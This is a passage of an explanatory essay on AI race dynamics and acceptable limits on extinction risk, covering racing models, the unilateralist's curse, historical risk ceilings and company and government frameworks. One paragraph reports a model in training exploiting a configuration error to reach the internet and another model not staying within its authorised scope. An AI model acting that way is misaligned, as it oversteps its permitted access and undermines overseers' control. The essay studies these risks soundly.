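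The company's leaders would die too, which gives them a personal reason to be careful. But as Bostrom notes, people who take part in a successful launch might receive an unusually large share of the profit and glory. If success would double the value of a leader's life but make other people's lives only 10% better, the break-even probability is 50% for the leader and 9.1% for the others.

Legal liability can make companies take into account the harm they do to others, but no court could collect damages after extinction. Tan (2025) argues in *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* that liability would still help, because the same faults could cause both smaller disasters and extinction. A company that fears paying for the smaller disasters has a reason to fix those faults. But a company can't lose more than it owns, so very large penalties would deter it only if it also had to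 buy insurance or set money aside.

### If we don't, someone else will

In 2023 Sam Altman of OpenAI, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind and Dario Amodei of Anthropic signed a statement that "mitigating the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority". Their companies have kept building more powerful systems. Anthropic justifies this by arguing that if powerful AI is coming anyway, developers who care about safety should be among the leaders.

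Suppose again that a rival is ready to build a system, this time with a 10% risk of extinction, and that your company could build one first with an 8% risk. Going first would lower the risk, but it would be safest if neither company launched. If success by either company would make the future 5% better, going first is better only if you are at least 62% sure that the rival would otherwise go ahead.

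The case for going first also requires that your rival's plans don't depend on yours. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) argues that racing makes opponents more likely to race and leaves less time for safety. If competition raises your risk to 11% and your rival's to 13%, and each of you is equally likely to win, the overall risk is 12%. Letting the rival build at its own pace would have been safer. Both companies may also believe they are the safer one, in which case at least one is wrong.

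*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models how competition reduces safety. Each of n teams has a random capability between 0 and μ and chooses a safety level s between 0 and 1. The team with the highest value of capability minus safety wins. Its system works with probability s and otherwise causes a disaster. A team's payoff is 1 if its own system works, 1 − e if another team's does, and 0 if there is a disaster. The "enmity" e is 0 if teams don't care who wins and 1 if they consider a rival's success as bad as a disaster.

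Suppose first that teams don't know anyone's capability, including their own. A team that lowers its safety by a small amount ε raises its chance of winning by ε/μ, and winning instead of a rival is worth s × e. But it would have won anyway in 1/n of cases, and in those cases it has added ε to the risk. The gain and the loss balance when

**s = μ / (e × n),**

and teams choose full safety if this is 1 or more. The table uses the model's formulas to give the chance of disaster when μ = 2, so that capability varies twice as much as safety can.

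| Teams | Enmity | No capabilities known | Each team knows its own | All capabilities known |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 2 | 0.5 | 0% | 19% | 23% |
| 2 | 1 | 0% | 33% | 42% |
| 5 | 0.5 | 20% | 44% | 45% |
| 5 | 1 | 60% | 67% | 67% |

More enmity between teams raises the risk, and in most cases so do more teams. Knowing rivals' capabilities raises it too, because a leader who knows that a rival is close behind has to cut precautions to stay ahead. When all capabilities are known, the leader's safety level is its lead divided by the level of enmity, e, up to a maximum of 1. With e = 1 and a lead of 0.3, the chance of disaster is 70%. Armstrong and colleagues suggest merging teams, building trust between them, and favouring technical approaches in which cutting corners brings little advantage.

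The model shows how a race can reduce safety, but its percentages aren't forecasts. It assumes that teams can't choose to stay out of the race. An enmity of 1, which means a team considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster, is also strange if disaster means extinction, since the losers would at least be alive after a rival's success.

### Whether a worse catastrophe stops the race

Tan argues that the prospect of even a terrible catastrophe won't stop a race once it is under way, because the catastrophe would hit the loser as hard as the winner. In a simplified version of the race, you and another developer compete for a prize worth 1. Whichever system comes first has a 10% chance of causing a catastrophe in which each of you loses D. If both of you build, you each have an even chance of being first. The table shows your expected result.

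| Cost of catastrophe (D) | Both wait | Only you build | Only your rival builds | Both build |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 5 | 0 | 0.4 | −0.5 | −0.05 |
| 20 | 0 | −1.1 | −2 | −1.55 |

If your rival will certainly build unless you build first, going first improves your result by 0.9, whatever D is. Tan uses the term "suicide region" for the conditions under which developers launch despite an expected loss, and finds that this region grows as the catastrophe gets worse.

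But if your rival will wait as long as you do, your best choice depends on D. When D is 5, you and your rival face a prisoner's dilemma. Each of you gains by building alone, so you both build and end up worse off than if you had both waited. When D is 20, you lose by building alone, so neither of you has a reason to move first. Tan discusses a model by Abraham, Kavner and Moon in which restraint is stable for this reason, and says the model describes the situation before a race begins. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (2026) also argues that self-interest could lead countries to a moratorium, and allows the harm from losing control to exceed the benefit of a safe victory.

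These results conflict less than they seem to, because they rest on different assumptions about what the rival will do. Fear of catastrophe can hold developers back if they can check that their rivals have stopped. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) warns that racing is likely to promote secrecy, which would make such checks harder and limit public debate. Tan also proposes sharing the prize. If the two developers had a binding agreement to split it equally, neither would gain by being first.

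### The unilateralist's curse

A reckless launch doesn't require greed or enmity. Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg (2016), in *The Unilateralist’s Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity*, consider people who all want what is best for everyone but make independent errors of judgement. If any of them can act alone, the most optimistic one decides for all. When each of N people has a probability p of wrongly judging a harmful action to be good, the chance that at least one goes ahead is

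**1 − (1 − p)^N.**

If five developers each have an independent 20% chance of error, the chance that at least one errs is 1 − 0.8⁵, or 67%. With ten developers it is 89%. The unilateralist's curse is weaker if developers rely on the same evidence, because they then tend to be right or wrong together. Bostrom and colleagues give the example of Thomas Austin, who released a couple of dozen rabbits in Australia in 1859. Many other people could have done so, but one person who expected little harm was enough.

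Sharing evidence and arguments may bring the developers closer to agreement. If they still disagree, each can correct for the curse by estimating the launch's value on the assumption that everyone else judged it harmful, much as a sensible bidder avoids overpaying at an auction. In one example, estimates are typically off by 1, and the true values of possible actions vary by about as much. Someone deciding alone should act on any estimate above 0, but if four people can each act separately, each should act only on an estimate above about 1.

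They can also leave the decision to the group. If the five developers vote and follow the majority, the chance of a wrong launch falls from 67% to about 6%. Even letting any one member decide for the group would lower it to 20%. In a precedent from biology, American microbiologists agreed in 1974 to stop research on recombinant DNA until they had discussed its dangers, and the Asilomar conference produced guidelines the following year.

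A vote among developers leaves out most of the people at risk. It also leaves out those who could have built such a system but decided it was too dangerous, so the voters will tend to be optimists. Bostrom and colleagues recognise both problems and leave open who should vote.

Bostrom and colleagues also admit that individuals who defied their peers have often done good. Daniel Ellsberg, the economist behind the urn experiments, leaked the Pentagon Papers about the Vietnam War, although most colleagues with access would presumably have voted against it. *The Unilateralist's "Curse" Is Mostly Good*, a forum post, treats this record as a reason to reject the principle. Bostrom and colleagues suggest, however, that people may remember the successes better than the failures. The record is also a poor guide to whether to launch a system that might kill everyone, because nobody could reverse that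 mistake or learn from it.

In September 2026 some company heads called for a more collective approach. Amodei's essay *We Must Pace the Frontier* proposed placing outside evaluators inside AI companies, coordinating the pace of progress across the industry, and cooperating globally. The news agency ANI reported that Altman agreed that "we need to pace the frontier" and that Elon Musk wrote "Dario is right". Anthropic committed to hosting evaluators, and Altman promised that OpenAI would do the same, but companies can host evaluators without slowing down.

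A few days later, according to ETV Bharat, Mark Zuckerberg of Meta implied that an industry-wide slowdown wasn't necessary. The unilateralist's curse also applies to agreements that any one party can spoil. If a worthwhile pause needs all five developers, and each has a 20% chance of wrongly refusing, the chance that it fails is again 67%.

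## Setting a limit on acceptable risk

Developers who agree to slow down still have to decide how much danger is too much. In the calculations so far, the acceptable risk rises with the expected benefits, so large enough benefits can justify almost any risk. Regulators of reactors and aircraft usually set a maximum probability of disaster in advance instead, and refuse to approve anything above it. Such limits range from one in 10,000 a year to far below one in a trillion, whereas the models in earlier sections mostly gave break-even probabilities between 2% and 97%.

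### Igniting the atmosphere

A famous limit on acceptable risk comes from the Manhattan Project. According to Nautilus, Robert Oppenheimer told the physicist Arthur Compton in 1942 that an atomic bomb might start a runaway fusion reaction in the air's nitrogen or the oceans' hydrogen. Compton told the writer Pearl Buck in 1959 that it would have been better to accept Nazi slavery than to risk "drawing the final curtain on mankind".

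Taken literally, that sets the limit at zero. But the science writer Horgan, in *Bethe, Teller, Trinity and the End of Earth*, says Buck reported that Compton approved the test after calculating odds "slightly less" than one in three million. In other quotations of Buck's article, the figure is three in a million, which is nine times as large, and is a limit that Compton set beforehand. About 2.3 billion people were alive in 1945, so the two figures amount to about 770 and 6,900 expected deaths.

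Neither figure is good evidence of what the physicists believed. The interview took place 14 years after the test, and in a later version of his piece, *Oppenheimer, Bethe and the Doomsday Hypothesis*, Horgan writes only that Compton "allegedly" gave the number. Hans Bethe, who led the theoretical work at Los Alamos, told Horgan he had been completely certain that the air wouldn't catch fire. The physicists' written analysis, which Emil Konopinski, Cloyd Marvin and Edward Teller finished in 1946, compares the energy such a reaction would release with the energy it would lose, and contains no probability. Compton, an administrator, may have named the highest risk he would accept and then heard from his colleagues that there was no danger. In that case, the number was not an estimate of the actual risk.

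Compton compared the danger with Nazi rule, but that comparison was also out of date by the time of the first bomb test in July 1945, because Germany had surrendered two months earlier.

### Colliders, reactors and AI

Before a new particle collider opened on Long Island in 2000, one group of physicists used astronomical evidence to argue that it had less than a 1 in 50 million chance of creating a particle that would destroy the Earth. The physicist Adrian Kent replied in 2004 that, with six billion people alive, this bound still allowed for 120 expected deaths. By his calculation, treating the collider as strictly as regulators treat radiation would require a risk below about one in 10^15 a year, even if future generations counted for nothing. (A second group of reviewers relied mainly on theoretical arguments that such a disaster was impossible.)

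Risk limits for ordinary industries are much higher. *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung, 2024) lists many of them. In Britain, the risk a nuclear plant poses to a member of the public is unacceptable if the chance of death is more than 1 in 10,000 a year, and "broadly acceptable" if it is below 1 in a million. Limits on the yearly chance of an accident that kills 1,000 people range from 1 in a million to 1 in 100 billion across countries and industries.

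The computer scientist Stuart Russell (not the philosopher who wrote about fanaticism) reasons in *We could coexist with superintelligent AI. But we don’t understand the risks* (2025) that if a one in ten million chance of a reactor meltdown per year is acceptable, the acceptable chance of extinction must be between one in 100 million and one in a billion. He doesn't give a period for the extinction figure there, but a podcast summary by Shortform gives it as a yearly limit.

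His starting point is a thousand times stricter than American regulators' usual benchmark for serious damage to a reactor core, which is 1 in 10,000 per reactor per year. If all of the world's 400 or so reactors ran at that benchmark, one would suffer such damage about every 25 years. Designers of some newer reactors calculate chances close to his figure.

Russell adds that today's AI systems are "100,000 to a million times too dangerous". Multiplying his limits by those factors gives an extinction risk of 0.1%. The same article reports that heads of AI companies estimate the risk of catastrophic harm at 10% to 25%, which would be at least ten million times his limit. Russell's figure and theirs are consistent only if their estimates cover about a century, since 10% over a hundred years is roughly 0.1% a year.

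| Whose limit | What it applies to | Highest acceptable chance |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Compton, as Horgan reports it | Igniting the atmosphere in one test | 1 in 3 million |
| British nuclear regulator | Death of a member of the public, per plant and year | 1 in 10,000 |
| American aviation regulator | Failure that prevents safe flight and landing, per hour | 1 in a billion |
| Kent | Collider destroying the Earth, per year | about 1 in 10^15 |
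| Stuart Russell | Extinction through AI, per year | 1 in 100 million to 1 in a billion |

The acceptable chance of extinction depends heavily on the choice of precedent. A one-in-a-million yearly chance would satisfy the lower British limit, because each person's own risk would be one in a million, but it would mean 8,000 expected deaths a year. If the limit for 1,000 deaths should instead shrink in proportion as the number of deaths rises to eight billion, the acceptable chance is between about one in eight trillion and one in 800 quadrillion a year. Russell's figure lies between these two results, and the reactor comparison alone doesn't explain why extinction should be only ten to a hundred times less acceptable than a meltdown.

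### Why the ceilings are so low

Weighing benefits against harms can still produce a low ceiling on risk. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a reactor produces electricity for $50 million a year less than a coal plant, the next best source, and that a meltdown would cost $500 billion. The break-even probability of a meltdown is then 1 in 10,000 a year. It is low because the yearly saving is tiny compared with the damage a meltdown would do.

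The benefit from AI may be far larger, but it also depends on the alternatives. The table starts with a system that would either make every future year 10% better or kill everyone. It assumes that people expect the future to last 1,000 years and count every year equally. Each row adds one assumption to those above it.

| Assumption | Highest acceptable risk |
| --- | --- |
| The alternative is never to build the system | 9.1% |
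| A perfectly safe version would be ready in ten years | 1 in 1,100 |
| The limit should be ten times stricter in case the risk estimate is too low | 1 in 11,000 |
| It should be ten times stricter again because the people at risk haven't agreed | 1 in 110,000 |
| The future lasts a million years instead of 1,000 | 1 in 110 million |

The limit in the last row is about as strict as Russell's, even though it uses no special rule for extinction. If a safe version is coming, launching now gains only ten slightly better years and risks the whole future. The two tenfold margins are invented, but they affect the result less than the safe alternative and the long future do.

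Someone can reject the result by denying that waiting is safe. If other causes have a 1% chance of ending civilisation during those ten years, and a successful launch would remove that danger, the limit before the two margins is about 1%, even if the future lasts a million years. Bostrom's person-affecting view also keeps the limit high. At today's death rate, about 7% of people would die during the wait, so for someone who expects a successful launch to let people live for many centuries, the limit falls from 97% to no lower than about 7%.

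### Counting small risks together

A limit on the risk of each release is hard to judge without knowing how many releases developers may make. If the risks of separate releases are independent, they combine by the same formula as the errors in the unilateralist's curse. Twenty releases at 0.5% each have a total risk of 1 − 0.995^20, or 9.5%, slightly more than the 9.1% that would be acceptable for a single launch with B = 1.1. Five companies that each release a model every three months would reach this total in a year. After ten years and 200 releases, the total would be 63%, even though every release met the 0.5% limit. To keep the ten-year total at 1%, each release would need a risk below about 1 in 20,000.

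The risks probably aren't independent, because developers use similar methods and can make the same mistakes. In each row of the next table, the average risk per release is 0.5% before anyone has seen how earlier releases turned out.

| How the risks of twenty releases are related | Chance of at least one catastrophe |
| --- | --- |
| Independent | 9.5% |
| One shared flaw makes all twenty catastrophic or none | 0.5% |
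| A 10% chance that every release carries a 5% risk, and otherwise no risk | 6.4% |
| At most one of the twenty could be catastrophic | 10% |

When releases share the same possible causes of catastrophe, the total risk is lower, but more of it comes from the early releases. In the second row, all of the risk comes from the first release, and if it goes well, the other nineteen are safe. In the third row, ten releases without a catastrophe lower the estimated risk of the next from 0.5% to about 0.3%.

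A record of safe releases is less reassuring if each system is more powerful than the last. Suppose the first release has a 0.1% risk of losing control, and each later one is a fifth riskier than the one before it. The first nine releases would each stay under a 0.5% limit, but the tenth would exceed it. If developers ignored the limit and made twenty releases, the chance of losing control at least once would be 17%.

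A limit that covers only one danger, or a shorter period, has to be stricter to give the same overall protection. Koessler and colleagues describe how American rocket launches once had three separate limits of 30 in a million, for explosive debris, toxic gas and blast. The regulator replaced them with a single limit of 100 in a million, which left the total about the same. NDTV reported that Stuart Russell asked governments to set acceptable levels of risk for each type of consequence. Under that approach, ten separate limits of 0.1% could allow a total risk of nearly 1%.

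### Risk thresholds for advanced AI

At a summit in Seoul in 2024, 16 companies promised to define the point at which severe risks from their models would become intolerable, but they could choose what to measure. Koessler and colleagues compare three measures. The computing power used in training is easy to count and can help identify models that need further study, but it is a poor measure of how dangerous a model is. Tests of a model's abilities are a better measure, since a model that can't help anyone design a virus won't cause a pandemic that way. A risk threshold directly limits the probability and severity of harm, which are what people care about, but nobody can yet estimate these reliably.

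Koessler and colleagues recommend that a company or regulator first decide how much risk is acceptable, then work out which abilities would push the risk above that limit without further safeguards, and base its daily decisions mainly on tests for those abilities. If the limit were a 0.1% chance of a given disaster, and analysts thought that a model with some ability had a 2% chance of causing it, the safeguards would have to prevent 95% of that risk. Until risk estimates improve, Koessler and colleagues want them to inform decisions but not determine them. They think regulators have the most legitimacy to set the limits.

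Another difficulty is deciding what to compare the risk with. For cyberattacks, which happen anyway, they prefer to count only the increase that a new model causes. They class a system that escapes human control as a new risk, for which the total makes more sense than the increase. If each company counts only the increase and also subtracts the danger it expects from its rivals, all the companies may behave recklessly because each expects the others to.

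Later proposals ask developers for a safety case, which Feakins, Habli and Morgan (2026), in *Clear, Compelling Arguments*, define as a structured, defensible argument that a system is acceptably safe to deploy in a given context. Other safety-critical industries have long used safety cases. A safety case still depends on a separately chosen limit on risk. *Safety cases for frontier AI* (2024) treats "safe enough" as meaning that the system poses no unacceptable risk, which leaves open how much risk is acceptable.

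### What companies and governments do

As of the end of November 2026, the leading companies define their limits mainly by what a model can do. OpenAI's *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025) rates a model's capability as "High" if it could amplify existing routes to severe harm and "Critical" if it could create unprecedented ones. A High model needs safeguards that "sufficiently minimize" the risk before OpenAI deploys it. Two people could agree that a model is High but disagree about whether the safeguards must reduce the risk to 1% or to one in a million.

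Anthropic loosened its limit in February 2026, when it revised its Responsible Scaling Policy. It had promised to pause development if it lacked adequate safeguards. Semafor reported in *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* that the company would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor. The change makes sense as an expected-value calculation, because a pause achieves less when a rival carries on. But it gives up the main feature of a limit, which is that it applies even when keeping to it is difficult. Leads in this industry last a few months at most, so the exception may apply most of the time. According to Fortune (2026), Stuart Russell thinks the heads of the main companies all want to "disarm" but can't do it alone, because their investors would remove them.

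On 20 September 2026, a model that OpenAI was training exploited a configuration error to reach the internet, and the company halted training and evaluation of its most capable models for 11 days, according to IT之家's *OpenAI 自曝模型失控险情*. It also shelved the planned October release of GPT-6.1 Astra, which Reuters reported had not reliably stayed within its authorised scope in internal tests. These decisions show that a company can hold back a valuable model without a numerical limit, but not how large a risk it would accept. The September incident happened during training, so a limit that applies only to releases would not have covered it.

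On 28 September, OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* proposed requiring developers to produce structured safety documents before continuing any frontier training run that uses reinforcement learning (training by reward). Several senior managers would review the documents, and any of them could veto the run, as IT之家's *OpenAI 提出前沿 AI 训练安全指导原则* reports. If staff failed to acknowledge an urgent safety alert in time, the run would pause automatically. OpenAI calls full safety cases an "aspirational north star" and admits that it will be hard to make them as rigorous as those for aircraft or nuclear plants. The guidelines don't cover deployment, as The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer* points out. By November, however, OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* described safeguards at every stage from research to public release.

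On 30 November, OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future* made a broader proposal that the industry limit how far AI can surpass human abilities until developers can show that their safeguards are good enough. According to Anews' *OpenAI proposes limits on superintelligence to preserve human control* (2026), the first limit would depend on whether developers can reliably monitor a model's behaviour. To compare models, OpenAI suggests using perplexity, which measures how well a model predicts the next piece of text, along with other tests. Perplexity is easy to check, but like computing power it is a very indirect measure of risk, since two models that predict text equally well may have different aims and different access to the outside world. The proposal does not set an acceptable probability of losing control.

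On the same day, Amodei (2026) repeated in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* that the right choices can make the risks "very small", without saying how small they have to be. He calls a full pause infeasible and undesirable, and proposes laws that would require risk assessments, outside audits and safety standards that become stricter as models become more capable. He also wants developers to wait 60 to 90 days before using a new model to help build its successor. Gupta reports in *Anthropic CEO calls for AI ‘speed limits’, delays next frontier model* that Anthropic has postponed training its next flagship model until January.

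The waiting period would allow one developer at most four to six generations of models a year. At a risk of 0.5% each, the total risk would still be 2% to 3% a year, so a speed limit can't replace a limit on risk. In *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, the blogger thezvi objects that Amodei asserts without argument that careful practice can make the risk acceptable. Thezvi agrees that safeguards solve most of the problems with today's systems, but considers even Anthropic's standards woefully inadequate for superintelligence.

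Governments haven't set a numerical limit on acceptable risk. The EU's AI Act presumes that a model poses systemic risk if its training took more than 10^25 operations, and requires its developer to assess and reduce that risk. California's law on frontier AI defines a catastrophe by its size, such as more than 50 deaths or serious injuries from one incident, but covers any "foreseeable and material" risk of one without specifying a probability. US federal legislation has largely stalled, according to *Anthropic CEO names 5 principles for AI rules as Democrats eye oversight* (Stanton, 2026), though that may change when Democrats take control of Congress in January.

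Even the companies' critics disagree about what a law should do. *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that safety advocates complained in October that a leaked bill drafted by Anthropic would make a dangerous model harder to stop, and that the company promised to revise it. Representative Greg Casar and Senator Bernie Sanders want to ban superintelligent AI permanently, according to Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown*. Their ban would also limit AI's abilities, but developers couldn't get it lifted by making a safety case.

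### Whether to fix a number

The main advantage of a fixed ceiling is that it is hard to argue away. A company that wants to launch can always describe the benefits more generously. If it persuades a regulator that its system would make the future 10% better instead of 1%, the break-even probability of losing control rises from 1% to 9.1%, but a fixed ceiling stays the same. Koessler and colleagues add that companies have strong incentives to find a risk estimate acceptable once they have seen it, which is a reason to set the limit before estimating the risk.

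The same company could lower its estimate of the risk instead. To prevent this, Koessler and colleagues suggest bringing in outside assessors, or asking different people to estimate each step towards a disaster. Dividing up the steps can easily make the estimate too low. If the assessors give each of five steps a 10% chance of success, multiplying those chances gives one in 100,000. But an attacker who manages the first step is probably skilled, and if each remaining step then has an 80% chance, the chance of completing all five is about 4%. The assessors therefore have to estimate each step on the assumption that the earlier ones succeeded.

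Critics object that nobody can measure such small probabilities. To show from experience alone that a yearly risk is below one in 100 million, with the usual 95% confidence, people would need about 300 million system-years without a catastrophe. An engineering argument could replace that evidence, but the chance of a flaw in the argument would usually be far larger than the limit. For now, a limit as low as Russell's would therefore amount to a ban. His supporters can accept that, because they think developers should have to prove safety before going ahead.

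The objection has less force when a system is well above the ceiling. If the credible estimates of a system's risk run from 1% to 30%, it fails any limit below 1%, whichever estimate is right. Someone who weighs costs and benefits with a break-even probability of 9.1% has to know more about which estimate is right, because 9.1% falls within the range. Uncertainty about the risk can therefore be a greater problem for weighing each case than for a strict ceiling.

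A limit can also prohibit something that would make people safer. Suppose other dangers have a 2% chance of causing extinction over the next decade, and an AI system with a 0.5% risk would remove them. A limit of 0.1% on new systems would prevent the launch and leave people with four times the risk. Regulators could apply the limit to total risk instead, but both options would exceed it, so they would need another rule to choose between them. Choosing the option with the lower total risk would be sensible here, although a company might exaggerate the other dangers to get its system approved.

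The opposite mistake is to treat every risk below the ceiling as acceptable. That would allow a 0.09% chance of extinction in exchange for a slightly better search engine. Many industries avoid this by setting two limits. An activity is forbidden if its risk exceeds the higher limit. If the risk falls between the two, operators must reduce it until it is "as low as reasonably practicable", meaning that the cost of reducing it further would be grossly disproportionate to the benefit.

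Suppose the limits are 1% and one in a million, and a six-month delay would lower a system's risk from 0.3% to 0.1%. The delay would save 16 million lives in expectation, but about 31 million people die in six months. On expected value alone, someone who believes the system would prevent all those deaths and who counts only people now alive should launch at once. Under the two-limit rule they should probably wait, because a cost of about twice the benefit is hardly grossly disproportionate. If the delay saved only 100,000 lives in expectation, the cost would be about 300 times the benefit, and the rule would allow an immediate launch.
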